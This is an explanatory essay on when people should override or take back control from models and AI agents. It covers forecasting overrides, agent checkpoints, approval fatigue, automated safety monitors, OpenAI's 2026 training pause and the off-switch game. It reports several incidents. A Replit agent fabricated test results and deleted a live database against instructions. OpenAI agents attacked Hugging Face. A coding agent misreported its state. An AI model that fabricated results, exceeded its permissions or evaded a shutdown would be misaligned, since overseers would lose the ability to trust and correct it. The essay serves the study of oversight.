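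Introducing the test lengthened stays by about 25%, which indicates that it contained useful information. To find out whether managers added more, Hoffman and colleagues modelled a manager who values an applicant at

(1 − *k*)*a* + *kb*

Here *a* is the applicant's value to the firm, *b* is a quality that appeals only to the manager, and *k* is the weight the manager gives to *b*. The manager has some private information about *a*, for example from an interview. Managers make more exceptions to the test when this information is better or when *k* is larger. If *k* were zero, managers would make exceptions only when they knew something useful, so those who made more exceptions should get better hires.

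The firms' records suggest the opposite. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. Among 445 managers, those who made one standard deviation more exceptions had hires who stayed 6–7% less time.

Firms later hired some applicants whom a manager had passed over. Greens in this group stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. The gap between passed-over greens and yellows was only 4% and statistically uncertain. In the firms that recorded output per hour, exceptions brought no clear gain in productivity to make up for the shorter stays.

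This study was not an experiment, and the researchers could not see job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would seem to have made an exception. The negative result persisted when they looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this mistake is less likely. They caution that managers' knowledge may be more useful in skilled jobs with complex tasks.

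Hoffman and colleagues did not compare stable and unstable periods, so their finding supports only the part of the scaling rule that limits human decisions in calm conditions. Their method could also test the part that gives people more authority in volatile conditions. If a regime shift makes managers' private knowledge more valuable, the managers who make the most exceptions should start making better hires after the shift.

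### Few studies follow people and models through a shock

Studies that follow the same people and the same model through a sudden break seem to be rare, although the pandemic gave forecasters, lenders and investors a common shock. Such a study needs to measure the errors of both the people and the model, before and after the break. Suppose people's average error rises from 12 to 20, and the model's rises from 10 to 25. People become much less accurate, but they go from 2 points worse than the model to 5 points better. Measurements taken only after the break would not show whether people had always been better. The researchers would also have to use the model as it ran at the time, because a version retrained later would include data that nobody had during the shock.

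Such evidence is hard to collect in lending. A bank can't observe whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. In 2020 many lenders also let borrowers postpone payments, which delayed or hid the defaults that would have exposed bad decisions.

Investment funds have public results, but comparing them raises other problems. A quantitative fund uses computer models to choose its holdings, while a discretionary fund relies on its managers' judgement. The two kinds often hold different assets, so one may lose more in a crash for reasons unrelated to whether people or models made the decisions. People at a quantitative fund can also rewrite or switch off its model during a crisis, so its return may partly reflect human overrides.

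The closure of the New York Stock Exchange's floor better separates the effects of people from those of programs, but it began when the market was already turbulent. *The Case of Human-Machine Trading as Bilateral Organizational Learning* (Sturm, Koppe and colleagues, 2021) examines a smaller case at the asset manager Allianz Global Investors. Its traders carry out orders by choosing among algorithms, each with fixed rules for the timing and size of trades. A machine learning system learned to make the same choice. The traders and the system could do better together than either did alone.

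*Exploring Human and Artificial Intelligence Collaboration and Its Impact on Organizational Performance* (Sturm, 2023) describes how a company's traders and an AI system influenced each other. The traders picked 22 algorithms for the system to choose from and ruled some out for particular market conditions. The system also learned from the traders' results, and from 19 February 2021 it gave them advice. The records run from December 2020 to April 2021, so they don't cover the period before the crash of March 2020. Market conditions may also have changed between the weeks with and without advice. One of the researchers worked at the company as a trader and helped to introduce the system, which gave the team close access but made it less independent.

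### Why people override more when outcomes are uncertain

*People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) reports nine studies with 4,820 participants, in which people were less willing to use even the best possible algorithm when outcomes were harder to predict. This is a reason to doubt that a rise in overrides during turbulence shows people have noticed something the model lacks.

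Their explanation is that each additional unit of error bothers people less than the one before, so they care a great deal about the chance of an almost perfect answer. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* explains that people will accept more very bad forecasts in return for more very good ones.

Suppose that people's dislike of an error equals the square root of its size. A human forecaster is right half the time and wrong by 30 units the other half, so the average dislike is 2.7. In predictable conditions, an algorithm is always wrong by 1 unit, so the dislike is 1 and people choose the algorithm. In turbulent conditions, the algorithm is always wrong by 10 units, so the dislike rises to 3.2 and people switch to the human forecaster. They switch even if the forecaster has learned nothing new, and even though the forecaster's average error is 15 units, compared with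 10 for the algorithm.

This preference is reasonable when only a near-perfect answer is useful, as when someone has to guess an exact number to win a prize. But it is expensive for a bakery, which pays for every unsold loaf.

Seeing a model make mistakes has a similar effect. The forum post *Algorithm aversion* quotes five earlier experiments in which people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts lost confidence in it and became less likely to choose it over a worse human forecaster, even when they had seen the algorithm do better. The same reaction could lead people to abandon a failing model at the right time after a regime shift, but it would also lead them to abandon a good model in an environment that is volatile but has not fundamentally changed.

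Sinaiko's operators, who overrode their computer more under heavy loads, may have been reacting partly in this way. So a company can't use the number of overrides as evidence that conditions have changed or that its staff should have more authority. It has to compare each override with what the model would have done.

The companies in the forecasting study would have struggled to do this. Three had software for noting the reason for a change, but managers used it so irregularly that they couldn't explain their past changes from the notes. None reviewed why managers had misjudged the direction of demand. At the manufacturers, a third of the changes that followed a wrong one were also wrong. Fildes and colleagues suggest making managers choose a reason from a standard list, which would discourage unfounded changes and let a company check later which reasons had been good.

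### A simulated organisation in a changing world

There is little field evidence from real breaks, but a simulation can help clarify what might happen. *Coordinating Human and Machine Learning for Effective Organizational Learning*, by Sturm, Gerlach and colleagues, simulates organisations in which people and machine learning systems both contribute knowledge. It belongs to a line of research that began with organisation theorist James March's 1991 model.

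In March's model, reality is a list of facts, each with the value +1 or −1. Each employee has a belief about every fact, which can be +1, −1 or no opinion, and the organisation has an official set of beliefs. Two things happen in each round:

1. Employees replace some of their own beliefs with the official ones.
2. The official beliefs move toward those of the employees who are right about more facts than the organisation is.

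The official beliefs improve at first because the organisation learns from its best-informed employees. But everyone gradually comes to agree, and then nobody holds a different belief that the organisation could learn from, even where the shared belief is wrong.

In the model, turbulence is a small chance that each fact changes value in any round. If that chance is 2% and an organisation stops learning when it is right about everything, it would be right about roughly 72% of the facts after 20 rounds and 56% after 50, which is close to guessing. Each change lasts until the fact changes again, so turbulence here means a series of small regime shifts. The model therefore has little bearing on volatility around an unchanged pattern.

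Sturm and colleagues found that machine learning can reduce an organisation's need for people to search for new ideas, and that relying on knowledge from machines can help the organisation learn in turbulent environments. Learning this way required good coordination between people and the systems, and a large investment in setting the systems up.

That is an argument against giving people a larger share of decisions whenever the world changes. People in an organisation can hold on to the same outdated beliefs, and a machine that learns from fresh data may supply different ones. The benefit depends on the machine continuing to learn. In a thesis, Sturm warns that machine learning models tend to work less well than people's understanding when the context changes, which is a particular danger for a model that nobody updates.

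In March's original model, employees learn only from the official beliefs and never observe a fact directly, so none of them could notice a broken leg. A simulation built on that model may understate what people contribute when someone has seen the notice on the office door, and a company can't use it to learn how often this happens.

In the simulations by Sturm and colleagues, people's adjustments to the machines mostly helped, but under some conditions they helped less or did harm. This could happen in practice if managers correct a system because its output conflicts with what they already believe. If the bakery's program lowered its forecast after the offices closed, an owner who expected the old customers to return might keep raising it.

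## AI agents: when a person should take over and when to hand back

The bakery's program makes one forecast a week, so its owner has time to accept or change it. An AI agent may take dozens of steps in half an hour, each building on the one before. Someone has to decide at which steps a person should take over and when the agent should get control back. Researchers were working on this question in 2000 with agents that did office chores.

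### Ask, wait, then decide

A research group at the University of Southern California gave its members software assistants called Fridays. A Friday rescheduled meetings when its user was running late, volunteered the user for presentations and ordered lunch. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes how the researchers decided when a Friday should ask its user.

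The first version learned from users' past answers when to ask and when to act alone. After asking, it waited indefinitely for a reply, even while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a time limit, so that the agent asked the user, waited five minutes and then decided itself. Under this rule, one Friday agent wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because its user had not replied in time. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

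The equations that Scerri and colleagues developed imply a better rule. The agent should keep waiting until

cost of one more minute's delay = chance of a reply in that minute × how much better the user's decision would be

Users at their desks replied after five minutes on average, and users with a handheld device after an hour. Suppose the user's decision is worth 10 units more than the agent's, and delay loses 0.5 units a minute at first, a rate that doubles every five minutes. A user at a desk has about a one in five chance of replying each minute, so another minute of waiting gains about 2 units on average. The agent should wait up to ten minutes, when the loss from delay reaches 2 units a minute, and then decide. If the user is away from the desk, another minute gains less than 0.2 units, so the agent should decide at once. If the meeting is so important that the user's decision is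 worth 100 units more, the agent should wait about 27 minutes for a user at a desk and 9 minutes for one who is away.

The agent takes back control because each additional minute of delay does more harm than the last. If every minute did the same harm and a reply stayed equally likely, the agent would have no reason to stop waiting once it had started. It should then either decide immediately or wait for a reply, however long that takes.

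Turbulence can therefore shorten or lengthen the agent's wait. If it makes losses from delay grow faster, the agent should decide sooner, as under the inverse rule. If it widens the gap between the user's decision and the agent's, the agent should wait longer, as under the scaling rule.

A Friday could also give its user more time to reply by postponing the meeting for, say, 15 minutes. This is a safe holding state, but it inconveniences everyone else. The delay helps most when the user is moderately likely to reply, since it is wasted if the user never answers and unnecessary if they answer immediately.

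The final version planned sequences of actions, such as asking, postponing, asking again and then deciding. Ten people used it heavily from June to December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings without repeating the earlier serious mistakes. Users could also forbid particular actions, such as moving a meeting to lunchtime. Some adapted to the agent by arriving a minute or two early, in case it decided they were late.

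This evidence comes from the system's designers, and the worst result of a mistake was usually a wasted meeting. The model also treats each decision separately, although Scerri and colleagues acknowledge that a person who is sent many decisions is less likely to answer any of them promptly. Robotaxis in San Francisco ended up waiting for remote helpers for this reason.

### When one error leads to another

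A modern agent's decisions are rarely independent of each other. In one recorded session, a coding agent tried to read a file at the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. Three minutes later it reported that a setup step was missing, but it had already inspected the code that contained the step. Yan and colleagues call the failed read an action incident and the false report a state incident. They ask whether action incidents make state incidents more likely.

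They use a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of more events, much as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. In simplified form:

incident rate now = base rate + (1 − *e*) × (sum of the boosts from past incidents)

Each boost is largest just after its incident and then fades. The letter *e* stands for the effort spent checking the agent's work, from 0 for none to 1 for the maximum. In the main simulation, the base rate is 0.6 incidents per unit of time, and a project lasts eight units. One incident raises the rate by 0.5 to 1.1, and one unit of time later it has fallen to about 0.7. With checking at 90% of full effort, the rate would be only 0.65 immediately after the incident. Without checking, each incident would eventually cause half of another one on average.

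Yan and colleagues analysed logs from five software projects to test whether real agents make errors in clusters. They compared two models. Both used the project, the type of AI and how long the session had lasted, and one also used earlier incidents. The researchers fitted both models on 85 sessions and tested them on another 78, which contained 52 incidents. The model that included earlier incidents predicted better, by the equivalent of giving each of the 52 incidents about a third more probability.

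The sample is limited, because 49 of the 78 sessions had no incidents and only eight had more than one. On an earlier, smaller set of test sessions, the advantage could have been due to chance, and the memory did not help in one of the five projects. A second dataset strengthens the finding somewhat. In 950 runs of an agent benchmark, with failures in 270 of 9,017 decisions, past failures also helped to predict later ones.

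Better prediction does not prove that errors cause more errors, because a hard task can also produce several in a row. Yan and colleagues cite some experimental evidence that errors do cause more errors. In that experiment, planting errors in a model's earlier steps made its later steps less accurate. The effect did not appear in the tested models that reasoned before answering, so it may be weaker in current agents.

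### How much human time is worth paying for

The researchers then simulated a project with two modes. In human mode, a person chooses what to do and how much to check, while the AI still makes suggestions. In AI mode, the agent works alone with almost no checking. Human mode has a fixed cost of 3.25 per unit of time, and AI mode has a fixed cost of 1.5. Harder work adds to the cost in both modes, checking adds to it in human mode, and each handover costs 0.2. The score rewards good work and heavily penalises instability. The researchers trained a program on many simulated projects to learn a policy for when to switch modes.

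| Simulated setting | Human time if the AI starts | Human time if the person starts |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering at 0.5 times baseline | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Baseline | 46.4% | 58.4% |
| Clustering at 1.5 times baseline | 73.6% | 98.1% |
| Person's fixed cost at 0.75 times baseline | 76.0% | 99.6% |
| Person's fixed cost at 1.25 times baseline | 13.7% | 19.1% |

The first three rows support the scaling rule, since the person gets more control as incidents cluster more strongly. But the price of the person's time matters about as much. As that price rose from 0.75 to 1.25 times baseline, the policy used people much less, and incidents rose from about 5.1 to 6.2 per project when the AI started.

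The cost of using a person matters most when clustering is moderate. When clustering was weak and the AI started in charge, a person was in charge only 2.4% of the time even at a low cost, but with strong clustering that share was 64% even at a high cost.

The learned policy also beat both fixed arrangements. It scored −93.6 when it started in AI mode, compared with −98.1 for leaving the AI in charge throughout. It scored −94.7 when it started in human mode, compared with −96.0 for leaving the person in charge. A version that counted incidents but had no memory of their timing scored −97.2 from a human start, so switching control on poor information can be worse than never switching. The memory did not improve two other learning methods, so part of its benefit may depend on how the researchers trained the program.

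The policy handed control back to the AI gradually. In an example run, the longer the person went without an incident, the less they checked and the more likely a return to AI mode became. Doubling the handover penalty tended to keep control where it began, which made the choice of who starts more important. The share of time under human control fell from 46.4% to 43.0% when the AI started, and rose from 58.4% to 82.5% when the person did.

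### Assumptions that favour the person

The simulated person is reliable, never tires and understands the project as soon as they take over. The Air France pilots had none of these advantages when their autopilot disconnected. A simulated person who needed time to understand the situation, or who had lost practice while the agent worked, would be less useful than the table shows.

The model also assumes that the supervisor sees each incident immediately. In July 2025, a Replit coding agent fabricated data and test results, then deleted a live database despite repeated instructions restricting changes. A rule that counted incidents could have brought a person back before the deletion, but only if someone had recognised the fabrications. Yan and colleagues note that slow detection lets incidents build up before anyone takes over, which may make continuous supervision more valuable. That would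 favour the fixed rule.

Checking works in the simulation because Yan and colleagues assumed it would. They cite experiments in which human feedback helped models repair code, but those experiments do not establish how much a supervisor can slow a chain of errors. The policy also sets only how likely a handover is at each moment. Even at its most urgent setting, a handover takes a quarter of a unit of time on average. The model therefore concerns the share of decisions people make, and they leave emergency stops to a separate mechanism.

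All the turbulence in this model comes from the agent's own errors. The base rate never changes, so the model leaves out changes in the outside world, like the offices closing across the street from the bakery. Suppose a software library changes its commands and an agent keeps using the old ones. This raises the base rate, which checking does not reduce in the simulation. The errors might stop while a person does the work and return as soon as the agent resumes, so a quiet period is poor evidence that the agent has adapted to the change, even though it is good evidence that a chain of errors has ended.

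### How often to check

Zhou, Roy and colleagues report in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) that most agents complete a whole task before the user checks anything. An early mistake can then force the agent to start again, but a user who has to confirm every step might as well do the work. Zhou and colleagues watched eight people supervise agents and found that they commonly confirmed the result, looked for the error, corrected it and had the agent redo the rest. The researchers then calculated which checkpoints would minimise the expected time for all four activities.

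In a test with 48 participants, this schedule reduced task completion time by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. The agents in the test made mistakes for people to find, but users may stop looking if their agent is nearly always right.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, offer a simple formula for spacing checks. If each step is correct with probability *p*, and people want a probability of at least *t* that a stretch of steps contains no errors, the longest acceptable stretch is

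*L* = ln *t* / ln *p*, rounded down

If each step is 95% reliable and the target is a 50% chance that every step between checks succeeds, a person should check every 13 steps. The interval falls to six steps at 90% reliability and rises to 68 at 99%. This is a gradual version of the scaling rule. A supervisor who sees several errors can lower the estimate of *p*, the reliability of each step, and check more often without taking over the whole task. Li and colleagues also recommend a check before any irreversible action, however reliable the agent has been.

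### What users do when agents ask for approval

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how people supervise Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. At the time, the agent needed approval for each action by default, but users could have the program approve everything automatically. New users did this in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Although experienced users made fewer of the routine decisions, they interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users.

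Harder tasks had a similar effect. Among customers who build on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of the actions in the simplest tasks but 67% in the most complex. This is the opposite of the scaling rule, possibly because approving every step becomes impractical in a long task. In Claude Code, however, users were more likely to interrupt complex tasks. The agent also paused to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it.

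The reasons people interrupted the agent give the scaling rule some support. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude itself classified the reasons, and Anthropic could not read the underlying conversations to check its classifications.

Approval requests provide much weaker evidence of human judgement. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that frequent requests cause approval fatigue. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* gives an earlier approval rate of 93%, and by August 2026 users were approving 97% of requests. A high approval rate could mean that the agent was usually right, so Anthropic tested what happened when the agent was wrong.

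The test involved 1,053 paid developers. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the ordinary requests. Willison (2026), a software developer's account of the results, reports that only 13.6% of the developers refused it. An automatic classifier, which judges whether each action is safe, would have blocked 89% of these commands. According to Hyrax, people caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

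The value of regular checks depends heavily on these figures. In an example by Li and colleagues, a 100-step task has eight checks, each of which corrects 99% of errors. The risk that at least one check leaves an error in place is below 4%. If each check corrected only 13.6%, the upper limit on that risk would be almost 99%. Paid testers may care less about a project than its owner would, so owners might correct more errors, but most of the risk would remain even at a much higher rate.

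Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans an agent proposes but 3% of its individual requests. Some users may have changed their minds, but the gap suggests that they read plans and click through individual requests. People may therefore contribute more by deciding what the agent should do than by approving each command.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the classifier the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans, so people now approve far fewer actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the program goes back to asking the user for approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

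This is a working version of the scaling rule, with blocked actions as the trigger. The limit of three catches a sudden cluster, but the count resets as soon as an action passes. The limit of 20 catches a slow accumulation, but it counts a block from three hours ago the same as one from the last minute, whereas the memory used by Yan and colleagues fades gradually. Neither limit responds to a harmful action that the classifier misses. The user also receives the same kind of request that most of the tested developers approved without noticing the danger. A recent series of blocks might make people more careful, but the test did not measure that.

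Willison agrees that the classifier is better than constant approvals but wants more independent evidence. He gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to run a second, malicious package before testing the code. Each command would look routine, and he doubts any classifier could stop the attack. He would keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm, a limit that works even if no person or program notices the problem.

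### How OpenAI tightened control in 2026

A company that builds AI models can also take control back from them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI then used those failures to design new tests.

In August, OpenAI went further and paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence about the models' behaviour from smaller experiments. TechSpot traces these decisions to an attack by OpenAI's own agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to OpenAI's judgement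 that its new Astra model had "critical" cybersecurity capabilities. The judgement about Astra would have been a reason for more control even if nothing had yet gone wrong.

During the two-week pause, OpenAI strengthened its research environments, tested them with simulated attacks and extended its monitoring to more of its models' activity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that many other jobs would stay paused until the company had moved them to upgraded environments, giving priority to safety and alignment work.

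Anthropic took a different view that month. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report and saw no need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. By this reasoning, a company should decide whether to pause based on the state of its own safeguards, not on an incident at a competitor.

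OpenAI uses automated monitoring to detect problems that may require staff to pause a run. According to Help Net Security, classifiers continuously inspect the model's activity and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which alert staff to likely violations. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a procedure in which the alert should arrive within 30 minutes of detection. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they must pause the run.

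A serious problem could thus continue for an hour before staff paused the run, longer than Knight Capital's 45-minute failure. The procedure does handle doubt well, because the run stops unless staff can rule out a real problem. That default works for OpenAI because a paused training run is close to a safe state. Pausing delays the work and costs money, but the model does nothing while it waits. Stopping an agent halfway through changes to a live database may be less safe, and a halt doesn't undo what the agent has already done. A halt also works only if the model doesn't work around it, and the off-switch game examines when an AI would have reason to accept one.

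The two-week pause follows the scaling rule, since people took more control after an incident and later gave some of it back. The changes that came with it look more permanent. The wider monitoring and strengthened research environments apply even when conditions are calm, so they amount to a stricter fixed rule. The hold on the largest training run is also temporary in principle, but OpenAI tied its end to evidence about how the models behave, not to a period without incidents.

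When to return control to an agent depends on whether the incident reflects a temporary risk or a lasting weakness. In the model by Yan and colleagues, an incident temporarily makes further incidents more likely, so it makes sense to return control once that effect fades. But if an agent gets out of its test environment, the cause may be a weakness that was there all along. Two weeks without another incident would not repair it, so control should return when someone has fixed the weakness and tested the repair.

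## The off-switch game: what volatility does to the value of a human veto

People can pause an AI system only if it doesn't work around the pause. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model to study when a machine has reason to let a person stop it. The same model can be used to calculate how much a human veto is worth and whether it becomes more valuable as conditions become more volatile.

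### A machine that can act, ask or switch itself off

The game has two players, a person and a machine that tries to do what is best for the person. The machine is considering an action worth *U* to the person. The person knows *U*, which may be positive or negative, but the machine can only estimate it. The machine has three options:

- act without giving the person a say, which yields *U*;
- switch itself off, which yields 0;
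- propose the action and wait, so that the person can allow it (*U*) or switch the machine off (0).

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An assistant program called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob can tell, the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice refuses in the 40% of cases where the value is negative. In the other 60%, the booking is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. If Rob were more confident that Alice would want the booking and put its value between −10 and 90, asking would be worth 40.5 and booking without asking would be worth 40.

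Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that asking the person is never worse than the alternatives if the person always chooses correctly, and is strictly better if the action might be either good or bad. The machine benefits because the person's answer depends on *U*. If lightning switched the machine off at random, the interruption would carry no information, and the machine would do at least as well by deciding for itself.

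### How uncertainty raises the value of a veto

Without a veto, the machine acts if the average value of *U* is positive and otherwise switches itself off. With a perfect veto, the person gets *U* whenever it is positive and 0 whenever it is negative. The veto therefore adds

E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

where E is the average over everything the machine considers possible.

Suppose *U* follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The calculation needs two standard functions. φ(*x*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *x*, and Φ(*x*) is the share of its area to the left of *x*. The average of max(*U*, 0) is then μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ). If μ is positive, the machine would have acted anyway and gained μ, so subtracting μ leaves σφ(μ/σ) − μΦ(−μ/σ). A negative mean of the same size gives the same answer, so in general

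value of a perfect veto = σφ(μ/σ) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/σ)

With μ = 1 and σ = 1, the veto is worth 0.242 − 0.159, or about 0.08. With σ = 2, it is worth 0.704 − 0.309, or about 0.40. Doubling the uncertainty makes the veto almost five times as valuable, although the average action is as good as before. The share of harmful proposals rises from about 16% to about 31%, and the harmful ones do more damage on average.

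This is the best formal argument for the scaling rule. It also applies to a regime shift that doesn't increase volatility. If σ stays at 1 but the average value of the machine's actions falls from 1 to 0, the value of the veto again rises from 0.08 to 0.40. The bakery's program was in this situation after the offices closed.

### How many mistakes a person can make

Real people sometimes stop good actions and allow bad ones. Suppose a person chooses wrongly with probability ε, whatever the stakes. Each mistake loses the full size of *U*, because the person either gives up a benefit or accepts a harm. If *G* is the value of a perfect veto and μ is positive, the average size of *U* is μ + 2*G*. Deferring to the person then beats acting only if

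*G* > ε(μ + 2*G*)

With μ = 1, this gives the following limits:

| σ | Value of a perfect veto | Highest error rate at which deferring pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 0.08 | 7% |
| 2 | 0.40 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.76 | 30% |

People can therefore afford more mistakes when outcomes are more uncertain, which also favours the scaling rule. But turbulence can raise the error rate too, as it did for the pilots who met an unannounced stall. The result depends on which rises faster, the limit or the error rate:

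| Conditions | Error rate | Value of a perfect veto | Loss from mistakes | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm (σ = 1) | 5% | 0.083 | 0.058 | +0.025 |
| Turmoil (σ = 2) | 15% | 0.396 | 0.269 | +0.127 |
| Turmoil (σ = 2) | 30% | 0.396 | 0.537 | −0.142 |

If the human's errors triple in turmoil, the veto is worth more then than in calm, which supports the scaling rule. If they rise sixfold, the veto is worth having only in calm, so the inverse rule is right and human authority should shrink as volatility rises.

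This calculation treats large and small mistakes as equally likely. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assumed that people err mostly when little is at stake. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, made a similar assumption by adding random noise to the person's comparison of the two options, so that close calls often go wrong and obvious ones rarely do. With μ = 1 and the value of doing nothing fixed at zero, deferring is worthwhile under their formula if the noise has a standard deviation below about 0.9 when σ = 1, or below about 3.3 when σ = 2. If uncertainty doubled from σ = 1 to σ = 2, a person's judgement could therefore become three times as noisy and still be worth consulting.

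How far the formula supports the scaling rule thus depends on the kind of mistakes people make under pressure. The noise model fits a tired operator who can't choose between two similar settings, but people in the model rarely get important choices wrong. It therefore doesn't fit the operators at Three Mile Island, who made a very serious mistake after misunderstanding an instrument reading.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' own formula for the normal case covers both kinds of person:

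incentive to defer = σ² × (how strongly the person's choice responds to *U*) − |μ| × (chance that the person overrules the machine's best guess)

The response is the average increase in the chance of approval when *U* rises slightly. For lightning it is zero, so deferring can only lose value. For a person who always chooses correctly, it gives the value of a perfect veto derived above. A high σ multiplies the person's response, but it cannot help if their choices are unrelated to *U*.

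### Subtracting the cost of delay

In the original game, the AI loses nothing by asking. If waiting for an answer reduces the value of the outcome by *c*, deferring is worthwhile only if the net value in the table is greater than *c*.

A constant penalty for asking matters most in calm periods. With *c* = 0.05, the highest tolerable error rate falls from 7% to 3% at σ = 1, but only from 22% to 19% at σ = 2. This is a reason to consult people less in calm periods, consistent with the scaling rule.

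In a crisis, though, delay usually does more harm. In the last seconds of the Iberian blackout, for example, waiting meant losing the whole grid. Suppose delay reduces the payoff by 0.01 in calm and 0.3 in turmoil, and the person makes errors 5% of the time in calm and 10% in turmoil. The veto is then worth 0.025 − 0.01 = 0.015 in calm and 0.217 − 0.3 = −0.083 in turmoil, although the person's error rate in turmoil is less than half the limit of 22%.

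Time pressure can also raise the person's error rate. Benavoli and colleagues note that a person with too little time may choose at random, which is an error rate of 50%. At that rate, deferring to the person never beats the machine's best guess. Giving the person more time reduces mistakes but increases the harm from delay, so the best deadline allows more time than a guess takes but less than a full investigation needs.

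### Uncertainty that the person can resolve

In the off-switch game, the person knows exactly what the action is worth. In practice, the person shares some of the machine's uncertainty, and that shared part adds nothing to the value of the veto.

Suppose *U* is the sum of two independent parts, one that the person can judge and one that nobody can foresee. A sensible person vetoes the action when the part they can judge plus the average of the other part is negative. The value of the veto then follows the same formula, with σ replaced by *s*, the standard deviation of the part the person can judge. If σ rises from 1 to 2 entirely because of unforeseeable events, *s* stays at 1 and the veto is still worth 0.08. If the volatility also leaves the person able to judge less of *U*, and *s* falls to 0.5, the veto is worth 0.004.

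In the normal case, *s* equals σ multiplied by the correlation between the person's judgement and the true value. If σ doubles from 1 to 2 while this correlation falls from 0.9 to 0.4, *s* falls from 0.9 to 0.8. The value of the veto then drops from 0.06 to 0.04, even though outcomes are twice as uncertain.

The dam operator can resolve some of the uncertainty with a phone call from upstream, but not if the storm has cut the line. Measured volatility would rise in both cases. To decide whether human authority should rise too, a designer would have to estimate how much of the new uncertainty people can resolve.

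The machine's estimate of σ matters too, because the machine chooses whether to ask. Suppose the true σ has risen to 2 after a regime shift, but the machine still estimates it at 0.5. It would then put the gain from asking at 0.004, when the real gain is 0.40, so even a tiny penalty for asking would lead it to act alone. The medical models that kept reporting high confidence on unfamiliar scans failed in the same way.

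Designers can't avoid this simply by making a machine as uncertain as possible. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. More uncertainty than that made it more likely to defer but less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from. A standing right to stop the machine, which a person can use without being asked, at least does not depend on the machine's estimate.

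### Two kinds of mistake

A single error rate hides an important difference between stopping good actions and allowing bad ones. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, separated the two. Their machine needs only five quantities: the chance that the action is good, the average value of good actions and of bad ones, and the chance that the person decides correctly in each case. Their result holds for any distribution of *U*, including ones that look nothing like a bell curve. Deferring beats acting when

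harm prevented by correct vetoes > benefit lost through mistaken vetoes

Suppose that 80 of a machine's 100 proposals are good and produce 10 units of benefit each, while the other 20 are bad and do 30 units of harm each. In calm conditions, the person overseeing the machine stops 90% of the bad proposals and 10% of the good ones. These vetoes prevent 540 units of harm and lose 80 units of benefit, a net gain of 460. In volatile conditions, the same person becomes nervous and stops 95% of the bad proposals but also 80% of the good ones. The vetoes now prevent 570 units of harm but lose 640 units of benefit, a net loss of 70, even though the person catches more of the bad proposals.

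This worry has empirical support. Dietvorst and Bharti found that uncertainty makes people more willing to reject good algorithms. Approval fatigue has the opposite effect. A user who approves nearly everything blocks few actions, good or bad, so the veto does little except cause delay.

Wängberg and colleagues treat a mistaken person as someone who wants the worst outcome. Benavoli and colleagues find this counterintuitive and also object that the machine in this version never learns what the person prefers. The inequality holds despite the first objection because, with only two options, a person who chooses wrongly does the same thing as one who wants the worse outcome.

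### When a machine should obey orders it thinks are wrong

A machine that learns from many orders may come to know what a person wants better than any single order reveals. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that always follows orders with one that uses past orders to infer the person's preferences and then does what it thinks best. The paper proves that, if the robot's model is correct, always obeying is the best policy only when the person never makes mistakes. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot gains in the long run by sometimes disobeying, but the more slowly it learns from that person's orders.

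If people make more mistakes in turbulent conditions, a robot with a good model should obey less, which counts against the scaling rule. The result reverses if turbulence makes the robot's model wrong. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features that determined their value, a robot whose model lacked some of the features obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than a robot that always followed orders. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than one that always followed orders.

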